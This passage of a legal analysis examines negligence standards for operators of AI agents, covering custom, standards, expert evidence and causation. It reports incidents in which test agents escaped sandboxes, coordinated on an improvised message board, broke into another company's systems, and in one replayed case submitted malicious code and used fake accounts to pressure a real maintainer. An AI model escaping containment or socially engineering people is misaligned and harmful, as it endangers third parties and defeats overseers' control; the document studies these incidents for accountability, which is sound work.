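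People may also approve an agent's requests without reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely people supervise agents depends on their trust in the agent and the time they have. It also warns that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue. A jury that hears about an approval step should ask whether anyone was reading the requests.

Limiting an agent's credentials is not yet a custom, even though 74% of Baron's respondents agreed that agents often get more access than they need. People in the industry seem to know that its practice is lagging. A plaintiff can use Hand's reasoning to argue that the third of large firms that limit access are right and the others are "too slack".

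Live monitoring is about as common. Deloitte estimates that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lack mature controls for agents, such as real-time monitoring and clear rules on what needs human approval. A plaintiff suing an ordinary business would have very little evidence that network limits are customary, but one suing a laboratory over a hacking test could argue credibly that isolation is customary unless the tester deliberately chooses otherwise.

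These figures need some caution. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey that Baron reports and helped write its questions. A security company co-published the survey that Lagonsin covers. Such companies gain when surveys reveal gaps. About 18% of Baron's respondents said their organisations used no agents at all, which may have lowered some of the percentages. A court would also need evidence of practice at the time of the accident, and a survey from January 2026 may be out of date for an intrusion that December.

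### A company's own rules

A plaintiff who can't prove an industry custom may cite the defendant's own policies instead. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on a puddle at a store in Indiana. The judge told the jury that it could treat the company's rules on spills as evidence of what the company recognised as ordinary care. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial over this instruction. It explained that a company may ask more of its staff than the law requires, and that the company's own opinion of what is careful does not set the legal standard.

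The objective standard under which Menlove lost protected the defendant here, because the company might have held itself to a higher standard than reasonable care requires. Without that protection, a laboratory with a demanding safety policy would be worse off in court than one with no policy.

Many courts still let jurors hear about a defendant's internal rules as one piece of evidence, and that evidence can be powerful. Suppose a laboratory's handbook tells staff to halt every agent after a serious alert, but the staff let the agents run. The handbook shows that the laboratory had considered the danger and thought halting the agents was feasible. The jury must still decide whether a reasonable laboratory would have halted them. A defendant that followed its handbook exactly faces the same test, because the handbook may have been too lax.

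A company's practices elsewhere in its business are often better evidence than its handbook. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards in OpenAI's commercial products would have detected the attack, so OpenAI can't easily argue that the technology to detect it didn't exist.

### Repairs after an incident

Within a week of each other at the end of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced tighter containment and closer monitoring. Anthropic had paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. A lawyer would naturally tell a jury that these measures, if they were sensible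 in August, would also have been sensible in July.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence largely forbids this argument in federal courts, and California has a similar rule for its state courts.

The rule has limits besides its exception for showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. It covers only measures taken after the injury, and OpenAI blocked weaknesses in its package service and revoked the agents' credentials in early July, before the agents got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face could therefore use those repairs as evidence of what OpenAI knew. Most federal appeals courts also apply the rule only to a defendant's own repairs, so someone suing OpenAI could probably cite Anthropic's repairs if the judge thought them relevant.

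Courts treat a party's statements differently from its repairs, and usually admit the statements against it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the company's incidents partly to "a failure of operational security", and a court would probably let a jury hear that. Courts disagree about whether to admit internal investigations conducted after an accident, but many do. The phrase is not a confession of negligence in the legal sense, though jurors might take it as one.

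The rule also does not apply to later accidents. If a laboratory's agents escape in 2027, the containment and monitoring that its competitors adopted in August 2026 will be ordinary evidence of custom.

### Whether operators should get the professional standard

For most defendants, custom is only evidence of what reasonable care requires. Doctors traditionally get more protection. In many American states, a doctor who follows the accepted practice of the profession is not negligent, so the patient needs an expert to say what that practice is. Some states now let jurors ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, even if most doctors do something else.

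The best-known American departure from the doctors' rule is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen the same eye specialists for years before they tested her for glaucoma, when she was 32 and had lost much of her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, among whom only about one in 25,000 had the disease. Washington's supreme court held the doctors negligent anyway, without leaving the question to a jury, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The court quoted Hand's opinion about the tugs. Few courts have followed *Helling* in medical cases.

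English law also defers to doctors. John Bolam broke both hips during electroconvulsive therapy at a London hospital, where the doctor had given him no relaxant drug and staff had not held him down. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. Bolam lost his case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even if other doctors would have acted differently.

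In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about whether a doctor should have put a tube into a small boy's airway, the House of Lords added that a court must be satisfied that the experts' opinion has a logical basis. In rare cases, a court can reject a practice that respectable doctors support. The boy's family still lost because the court found the defence expert's view defensible.

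A rule like *Bolam* would greatly benefit operators. They could defend leaving a network open or an agent unmonitored by finding a few respected engineers who did the same.

In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi considers whether courts should apply the professional standard to AI developers. He argues that judges defer to doctors because patients can suffer terribly even when the doctor does everything right, which gives judges reason to distrust a jury's instincts. He doesn't think the deference comes from doctors' degrees and licences, since it began before medicine had the modern trappings of a profession. His criteria for the standard are that the work depends on uncertain judgment, can cause serious harm that nobody can wholly avoid, and provides an essential service to society.

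Choi thinks AI development meets the first two conditions. Training a model involves much trial and error, and even competent developers produce models that sometimes do harm. But in 2024 he did not regard AI as an essential service, so he preferred strict liability at that stage and expected courts to revisit the choice of negligence standard once AI became an ordinary part of life. That may happen soon, since 73% of respondents in Baron's survey expected agents to become very important or critical to their organisations within a year. However, an agent that is critical to its operator may be of no use to a stranger whose server it enters.

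Crootof shows that OpenAI could lose a case over harms it had predicted if the court applied ordinary reasonable care, but could win if the court applied industry custom, by arguing that it does more than most of its competitors. She also asks whether courts have to apply the same standard to every mistake, since they already judge some medical mistakes, such as filling a prescription with the wrong drug, by ordinary reasonable care.

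Splitting the standard by the kind of task makes sense for agents. Training a model to respect limits requires difficult judgments, and courts might reasonably come to defer to specialists on them. Checking that a test network is closed takes much less expertise and is closer to reading the label on a pill bottle. A professional standard also depends on accepted practice, and operators have very little of it. If courts adopted a professional standard now, a few laboratories could determine through their own habits how much care they owed everyone else.

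England has some recent guidance on this from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports and which clarifies how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

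According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would judge professionals who use AI against a reasonable body of their profession, and other people against a reasonable person in their position. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) confirms that *Bolam* still applies to doctors. A hospital that runs an agent could therefore rely on medical opinion when a patient sues over treatment. Its argument for relying on that opinion would be much weaker if the agent broke into another company's computers, because medical opinion doesn't concern network security.

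*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) notes that the taskforce expects industry guidance and expert evidence to be a "useful yardstick". The taskforce also thinks professionals may be negligent if they fail to use AI when competent colleagues would, for example if a solicitor never suggests an AI tool for searching a huge set of documents. A tool that was optional when few people had it can become part of reasonable care, as radios did for tugs.

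The taskforce is more cautious about developers. It compares a company that builds a general-purpose model to a manufacturer of knives, and says the company is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. That reasoning would not have helped OpenAI in July, because OpenAI was using its own model. The taskforce also suggests that a developer who issues updates to fix dangers may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. This could discourage repairs, which is the effect Rule 407 exists to avoid. A&O Shearman thinks that the fear of liability for failing to update will probably matter more.

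### How insurers and customers turn practice into custom

Insurers can get companies to adopt a precaution faster than courts can. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes how an insurer could charge less to companies that meet safety standards or obtain certification, as car insurers do for careful drivers. An insurer can also require a particular control as a condition of cover. Once most companies have adopted that control to get insurance, a plaintiff can present it as industry custom.

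Cyber insurance has already worked this way. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly claimed to require a second proof of identity, besides a password, for access to its systems. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, which gave other companies good reason to check what they had told their own insurers.

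Insurers' clearest move on AI so far has been to withdraw cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Suppose the repair firm whose agent defrosted the wrong freezer had such an exclusion in its policy. Its insurer would probably refuse to pay for the fish, and the firm would have to buy separate cover from an insurer that might ask how it restricts its agents. But if insurers exclude agents and offer no other cover, operators learn nothing from them about which precautions to take.

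American courts do not let a plaintiff use the defendant's insurance to prove negligence. A plaintiff would do better to have an underwriter testify about what insurers generally require.

Customers exert similar pressure through contracts, which the UK taskforce expects to be the main way companies divide responsibility for AI. A customer can demand a warranty that the agent has limited access, or an indemnity against losses it causes. A&O Shearman points out that firms that build products on someone else's model may end up giving customers promises that their own supplier won't give them. Laboratories are customers too, and Anthropic's changes in August included new rules for the outside companies that test its models. If other laboratories impose similar rules, testers who work for several of them will carry the same practices from one to the next.

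Okta's *Survey* of companies that buy business software gives some idea of what they want. Excessive access was their second-highest security concern about agents, and the benefit they cited most often for a new access protocol was being able to see and cut off agents from one place. Okta promotes that protocol and so has an interest in this result, but it is consistent with the other surveys. However, buyers mostly want to protect themselves, so they will ask how fast they can cut off an agent that is reading their own files but have much less reason to ask whether it can get into anyone else's.

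## Using published technical standards as evidence

In October 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that the leading laboratories rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their agents during tests, because there is so much data to review. The same month, three federal agencies advised laboratories not to depend on AI monitors alone. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports both. A laboratory sued over an escaped agent could cite industry custom in its defence, and the plaintiff could cite the agencies' advice.

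A technical standard is a document in which a standards body, government agency or trade group sets out how to do something. Most are voluntary. A standard can recommend a precaution before anyone takes it, so a plaintiff can rely on one before most of the industry has adopted the precaution. But unlike an industry custom, a new standard doesn't show that anyone has made the precaution work, only that the organization that issued it expected it to work.

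### What 107 cases show

*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examines how American courts treat standards. Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" close to "liability", reviewed the results by hand, and kept 107 cases that discussed standards in a relevant way. Many concern ordinary products such as ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets. Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable.

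Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their sample is too small for statistical analysis and includes only reported cases. If a standard was so damaging that the defendant settled at once, the case would probably not appear in the sample. They also don't count how often a standard decided the outcome, so "almost never" is their judgment from reading the opinions.

ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the parts that report the survey and apply it to AI. Hurwitz gave it the case summaries and an outline, asked it to look for further patterns, and revised the result. He also tested it, for example by telling it that it had made at least one citation error and asking it to find one. At least one error seems to remain, because a footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which appears to merge two cases that the article discusses elsewhere. The main finding is probably still right, since courts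 have long treated custom the same way, but a lawyer should read the opinions before citing any of these cases.

### What the documents tell operators to do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes guidance but doesn't enforce it. DLA Piper's *NIST unveils Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) notes that NIST released the framework on January 26, 2023, "for voluntary use". The framework groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Most of it is advice to think about risks, and it leaves the choice of precautions to each organisation. A useful exception for agents is the recommendation that organisations have a way to switch off a system that departs from its intended use, and make someone responsible for doing so.

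ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023, requires an organisation to assess risks, assign responsibilities, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. But as Hurwitz and Lu point out, the standard covers a management system, not any single measurable safety property. A certified company could therefore still leave an agent's network open.

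OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security failures in software, is more specific. Its 2025 list for language models includes "Excessive Agency", an entry that AgentScout's *NIST CAISI* (2026) describes as aimed at unchecked autonomy. The remedies are to give an agent fewer tools and narrower permissions, and to have a person approve high-impact actions. In December 2025 OWASP added a separate list of ten risks for agents, including "rogue agents".

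NIST's own work on agents is mostly unfinished. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and promised guidelines "in the coming months", according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). A NIST concept paper covers how to identify agents and control what they may access, but Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that a practical guide will follow only if the project goes ahead. By late October, NIST had published two posts in a blog series on the subject, the second of which was Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against agents and how to limit them, with comments open until December 18.

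The most useful document for a plaintiff is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 16, 2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure. It contains ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", now the government's preferred term. They advise operators to give agents only the access they need, run drills, keep evidence, warn affected outsiders, notify the government, and strengthen containment before restarting after an incident. Johnson adds that the agencies want senior executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart.

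### Using the October guidance against OpenAI

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence and offered the October guidance as evidence, OpenAI would object that the guidance came out three months after the attack.

The cases in the survey suggest that this objection would only partly succeed. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), as Hurwitz and Lu describe it, Mississippi's supreme court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a case about a lift that tipped over, a federal appeals court let the plaintiffs use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. Hugging Face could likewise use the October guidance to show that OpenAI could have taken a precaution in July, but it would need older evidence to show that OpenAI should have known to take it.

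The guidance itself helps with that, because the agencies support much of their advice by citing NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, whose current version dates from February 2024.

| October 2026 advice | What happened in OpenAI's tests | General rule the agencies cite |
|---|---|---|
| Limit network access, with a strict list of approved destinations where possible | Agents reached the internet through the package service | Protect networks from unauthorised access and use |
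| Limit communication between agents to intended channels | About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board | The same |
| Expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently | Agents took over the package service, then escaped through a different flaw | Assess threats and plan responses |
| Build ways to stop agents rapidly | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Contain incidents |
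| Give agents clear instructions about the limits of the task | OpenAI left out instructions against harmful actions | None |

OpenAI could reply that nobody would know from such general rules to look for agents leaving each other messages. That argument is fair for the message board but much weaker for network access, which security engineers restricted long before agents existed. Courts can also be flexible when no standard fits exactly. Hurwitz and Lu report that in *Jaycox v. Terex* (2021), a federal court let an expert rely on an equivalent standard and left the jury to decide how much weight to give that evidence.

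None of this will matter much for an attack in 2027, because a laboratory whose agents escape then will have had the October guidance for months.

### Whom a standard addresses, and who wrote it

The agencies wrote the October guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they add that it "may also apply to deployers". It therefore fits OpenAI closely but is a poor standard for judging the six-person repair firm whose agent defrosted the wrong freezer. A lawyer suing the firm would do better to cite OWASP's lists or NIST's 2023 framework, which covers organisations that use AI without developing it.

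A court may refuse to apply a standard to a party it wasn't written for. Hurwitz and Lu describe *Almonte v. Averna Vision & Robotics* (2015), in which a federal court in New York refused to let an expert use workplace safety rules written for employers to evaluate a manufacturer, but accepted the expert's use of a mechanical engineering standard. Since an agent may have a developer, an operator and a user, litigants will probably argue often about which of the three a standard was meant for.

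A standard's weight as evidence also depends on who wrote it. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia treated ISO's careful drafting process as a reason to trust its standards, though it would not tell jurors that violating one was automatically a breach. Finished government guidance should also carry weight. NIST's November draft is weaker evidence of consensus because the agency is still seeking comments on it, but a plaintiff could use it to show that operators had notice of the attacks it describes.

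### What a standard can prove, and what jurors may hear

In a negligence case, either side can use a standard as evidence of what reasonable care required. A standard can also show that a precaution was feasible, or that the defendant had reason to know of a danger. If a company advertises that it follows a standard, a plaintiff can use the standard to check that claim. Even if a defendant loses, compliance can protect it from punitive damages, because following a recognised standard suggests that it didn't consciously disregard the danger.

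A plaintiff might also argue that a company took on a new duty to strangers by promising to follow a standard. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts usually want proof that the promise increased the risk or that someone relied on it. A stranger whose server an agent enters has probably never read the operator's safety policy, so this argument will rarely help.

A court may exclude this evidence if the plaintiff sues over a defective product. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), a carpenter who fell through the platform of a mobile scaffold sued its maker under Pennsylvania's strict liability rules. The state's supreme court upheld a decision to keep the jury from hearing that the scaffold met industry and government standards. It reasoned that such evidence draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct when the jury should be looking at the scaffold. If Pennsylvania courts decide that an agent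 is a product, a developer sued under strict liability could not show jurors its ISO certificate, though an operator sued for negligence over the same incident probably could.

Even in a negligence case, a judge can exclude a standard that is likely to mislead the jury. An Ohio court did so in *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, where a toolmaker wanted to use a standard for hammers to show that the plaintiff had misused one. Jurors might have thought the standard bound the plaintiff. The October guidance poses a similar risk, since jurors may give a document with the NSA's name on it more weight than voluntary guidance deserves. A judge could admit it and remind them that nobody had to follow it. An expert will usually have to explain the guidance, and must first satisfy the judge under Rule 702 that their method is reliable.

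### Whether voluntary standards are becoming binding

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* claims that courts already use frameworks like NIST's "to define the standard of care". Nair (2026) goes further in *NIST's Agent Standards Are Voluntary*, which appears to be machine-written, and calls the agency's agent standards de facto binding before they exist.

Nair's legal support is weak. The article relies on *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a case brought after thieves stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group. The state's supreme court held that an employer must use reasonable care when it stores employees' data on internet-connected computers. It did not decide which technical standard would satisfy that duty. Nair credits the court with the idea that what people usually do is evidence of what they ought to do, but this is only the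 ordinary rule on custom, which doesn't make common practice conclusive. Nair also expects the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force to enforce NIST's standards, but an executive order created the task force to challenge state AI laws.

A better argument is that companies will follow voluntary standards to protect themselves, and so turn them into custom. Hurwitz and Lu's history of X-rays supports this. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and many doctors at first regarded them as a toy. Courts were admitting X-ray pictures as evidence by 1897, and surgeons were soon advised to take them in difficult cases, if only for their own protection. A laboratory's lawyers could easily give the same advice about the October guidance. Insurers and customers may also demand compliance, and some state laws reward companies that follow NIST's framework.

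Hurwitz and Lu nevertheless doubt that courts will soon treat AI standards as binding. Few courts have adopted any of them, and the survey found judges reluctant to treat even mature engineering standards as decisive. Judges also have no licensed profession of AI engineers to defer to.

Courts heard many railway accident cases for decades before the industry agreed on standards for couplers and brakes, some of which Congress then wrote into law. Car safety standards developed in a similar way. In both industries, the standards reflected what people had learned from earlier accidents. Governments and companies began writing AI standards before there was much of an accident record, so those standards are based more on prediction than on experience.

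That is a strong reason not to rely too heavily on NIST's 2023 framework or ISO/IEC 42001. It applies less to the October guidance, which the agencies wrote after a summer of escapes. Hurwitz and Lu published before those escapes became public. But the agencies had only a few months of incidents at a handful of laboratories to learn from, and nobody yet knows how well the ten practices work. The Future of Privacy Forum's claim is therefore too strong for now. A laboratory that ignores the October guidance will have to explain why, but a jury could accept the explanation.

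### Standards that companies write for themselves

If compliance helps in court, companies have a reason to write standards they already meet. They also have much of the relevant expertise, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* is openly meant to foster "industry-led" standards. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management is drifting towards practices that suit the workflows of large technology companies and do too little to reduce harm.

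Industries have packed votes on standards before. The steel industry once recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting, where they narrowly defeated a proposal to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel pipe maker behind the scheme could be liable under antitrust law.

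Lenient standards can also hurt people directly. William Snyder caught HIV from a blood transfusion during heart surgery in 1984. The American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for most of the country's blood banks, had advised against a screening test that might have detected some infected blood. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's supreme court held that the association owed patients a duty of care and upheld a verdict against it. Courts elsewhere have often refused to hold standards bodies liable, so someone harmed by an agent may not be able to sue ISO or OWASP successfully.

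The simpler answer, which follows from Hand's view of the tugs, is to let the jury find that the standard was too low. A plaintiff can use discovery to learn who sat on the committee and whether it dropped a stricter draft. Hurwitz and Lu note that the evidence in *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003) suggested a standards committee might not have represented a broad cross-section of interests. Even a mandatory federal standard can be too weak. *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) arose after the front seats of a Lexus collapsed onto two children and badly hurt them. Texas law presumed that Toyota was not liable because the seats met the federal strength standard, but the family overcame that presumption with evidence that the standard did not adequately protect the public.

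As with custom, courts should be wary when an operator cites its compliance with an industry standard as a defense to a stranger's claim. Developers and their customers can join the committee that drafts the standard, but the owner of a server that an agent might one day enter is unlikely to be on it. The same standard is better evidence against an operator that failed to meet it.

Courts could also rely too heavily on published standards. If plaintiffs can use every ambitious recommendation as evidence, companies will prefer standards that require a risk assessment and a policy, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, over ones that require closing off network access. Judges can reduce that danger by reminding jurors that a standard may require more than reasonable care, as Indiana's supreme court said of Wal-Mart's own rules about spills.

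## Proving breach and causation through experts

Jurors can't tell from reading the October guidance whether a list of approved addresses would have stopped a particular agent. American courts usually require expert testimony on questions beyond jurors' common knowledge, and a plaintiff who needs an expert but has none will normally lose before trial.

Jurors can decide some questions about agents without an expert, such as whether somebody should look into a serious alarm. But if the operator answers that the same alarm had gone off falsely 400 times that month, jurors need a witness who knows how often such alarms are false and what competent staff do about them. Proving causation will nearly always require an expert, because the jury has to compare what the agent did with what it would have done if someone had taken the missing precaution.

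### How a judge screens an expert

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with serious limb defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug both mothers had taken. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies, none of which found that the drug caused malformations. The families offered eight experts, who relied on animal studies, the drug's chemistry and a new analysis of the published data. The lower courts excluded their testimony because scientists did not generally accept their methods.

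In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the only test for admitting expert testimony in federal courts. The trial judge must decide whether an expert's method is reliable and whether it bears on the facts of the case. The judge can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what rules control its use, and how widely specialists accept it.

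The families still lost when the case went back to the federal appeals court in California. The judges said that the families needed evidence that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of these defects, because otherwise any particular child's defect would more likely have had another cause. The same calculation matters in cases about AI agents.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the screening to engineers and other witnesses who rely on experience. A tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan had blown out, killing a passenger. The tyre was bald in places and had two badly repaired punctures, but the family's expert blamed a manufacturing defect because he had found fewer than two of the four signs of abuse he looked for. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony because nothing showed that other experts used his two-sign rule, though it didn't doubt that he knew tyres.

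Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has spelled out that the party offering an expert must show four things to be more likely than not:

- the testimony will help the jury;
- it rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable methods;
- the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions for the jury about how much weight the testimony deserved.

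State courts have their own rules. California judges also exclude speculative expert opinions, while New York judges still ask whether specialists generally accept a new technique.

### Pictures of the inside of a leg

Courts have had to judge unfamiliar techniques before. In December 1896, a year after Röntgen discovered X-rays, Denver judge Owen LeFevre had to decide whether jurors could see X-rays of James Smith's thigh. Smith had fallen from a ladder and was suing his surgeon for missing a fracture. Courts normally admitted a photograph when a witness could swear that it looked like what it showed. Nobody had seen Smith's bone, but LeFevre admitted the X-rays anyway.

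The next year, in *Bruce v. Beall*, Tennessee's supreme court approved the use of an X-ray of a broken leg as evidence. The court warned that not every X-ray would be admissible, and told trial judges to check the skill and experience of whoever had taken it. Rule 702 now requires something similar. Surgeons could also compare X-rays with bones they had seen, so they soon learned what the technique could do.

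In a case about an agent, the closest equivalent to an X-ray is a replay, in which an expert runs the agent again under controlled conditions. A replay is harder to check than an X-ray because nobody can observe what the agent would have done under different conditions. The expert can at least check whether the replay reproduces the original behaviour when nothing has changed.

### Proposed Rule 707

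Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion. It does not clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output through a technician who ran the system but does not know how it works. This could easily happen with agents, because they produce too many logs for people to read. When Anthropic searched its records for intrusions like the four it already knew about, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A laboratory might offer a similar result to prove that its agents rarely escape.

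The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025, which would have applied the tests of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commenters thought the term too broad. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio (2026), a directory of expert witnesses. The American Civil Liberties Union thought the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. In testimony for a January 2026 hearing, the committee was urged to write standards for machines instead of borrowing those for human experts, and to take the extra time to get them right.

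In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead with the rule for now. Its redraft covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. It would allow other proof only "in exceptional circumstances". Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needed the rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

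Holding off on new rules for cases about agents seems reasonable. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general legal principles usually handle new technology better than rules written for it, and a judge can already demand evidence that a computer process gives accurate results. Even without a new rule, a party that used AI to search the logs would be wise to bring an expert.

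### Who knows how to run an agent

Rule 702 lets a witness qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. Most people with long experience running powerful agents work for a few laboratories and are unlikely to testify against their employers. Former employees may own shares in their old laboratory or have signed confidentiality agreements.

Plaintiffs can also look for experts outside the AI companies. Any experienced security engineer can explain how to close a network. METR has investigated OpenAI's agents, although OpenAI limited what it could examine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also has a good deal of experience. *Updates on AISI's work* lists attempts to defeat the laboratories' own monitors and a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of sandboxes. A judge can also appoint a neutral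 expert, though few do.

Under the official note to Rule 702, a witness who relies on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion, why it is enough, and how it applies to the facts. A witness who says only "I have run agents for five years and I would have stopped the test" does not meet that standard. The witness could instead describe every similar alarm they had handled, how often halting the agents had exposed a real problem, and how the alarm in this case compared. Published technical standards can support such an opinion if the expert explains why they suit this kind of operator.

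Even experienced operators quickly change their minds about which instructions agents need. AISI's agents attacked real people during tests in July 2026, and AISI later explained that it had not instructed them to avoid social engineering (tricking people into giving access). According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that with models trained to behave well, "previously, it was not clear that such instructions were necessary." An expert who calls that omission careless must show what operators knew in July, which may be less than they knew by October.

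### Would the precaution have worked?

A careless operator is liable only if the harm would not have happened without the carelessness. When a brake fails, an engineer can often say what a working brake would have done. An agent may act differently each time from the same starting point, because the model's output is partly random and a small early difference can change its later actions. So an expert can estimate only how often a precaution would have worked.

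Suppose an expert reruns an agent 200 times under each of three conditions. (The figures are invented.)

| Condition | Intrusions in 200 runs | Intrusions prevented | Range allowing for chance (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 60 | | |
| Network limits | 6 | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| Written warning | 48 | 20% | −11% to 42% |

The limits prevented 54 of the 60 intrusions, or 90%, so they would more likely than not have prevented the plaintiff's. The warning prevented 12, or 20%, and even the upper end of its range is below 50%, so the plaintiff's intrusion would probably have happened anyway. In the terms of the Bendectin case, omitting the limits made an intrusion ten times as likely, while omitting the warning made it only 1.25 times as likely, well short of double.

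But the 20% reduction is a net figure. A warning could stop 40 of the 60 intrusions and provoke 28 new ones, perhaps by drawing the agent's attention to a machine it would have ignored. The total would still be 48, but the warning would have had a two-in-three chance of preventing the intrusion this plaintiff suffered. The plaintiff would need evidence of that, such as reasoning logs in which the warning changed the agent's plans.

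Logs can make averages across runs unnecessary. If the logs show that the agent connected to the plaintiff's server at an address no sensible operator would have approved, a working network limit would have blocked that connection, regardless of what happened in the other runs.

The 50% threshold leaves a gap in the law. A written warning costs almost nothing, so an operator would probably be negligent under the Hand formula for omitting one that prevents a fifth of intrusions. But the operator could omit it every time, cause a quarter more intrusions than necessary, and never have to pay, because no single victim could prove that the warning would probably have prevented their intrusion. Some states let patients collect partial damages when a doctor's negligence reduced their chance of recovery, but courts have mostly limited that rule to medicine. A plaintiff would do better to test the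 combined effect of all the precautions a careful operator would have taken, since several weak ones might together prevent more than half of intrusions.

### The replay of the July test

AISI has since replayed its own incident. Willison (2026) quotes its original report of 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept the code. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

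During the attack, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would have stopped had it known they were real. They restarted it from just before it submitted the code, using an edited summary of its work so far, the kind that software writes when a transcript grows too long for the model to process. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16, while another model simulated the internet.

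The clarifications did not lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 still attacked in all 25 replays with all 16 in place. Yet once the summary contained about four of them, the model usually answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays.

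If the maintainer had suffered a loss and sued, this would be strong evidence against a claim that AISI should simply have told the model its targets were real. A claim that AISI should have forbidden the attack looks much stronger, because adding that order to the clarifications stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays. But the replays began when the model was already about to attack, and the order was in a summary of the model's work. An operator would normally put the order in the original instructions, where it might have worked better or worse.

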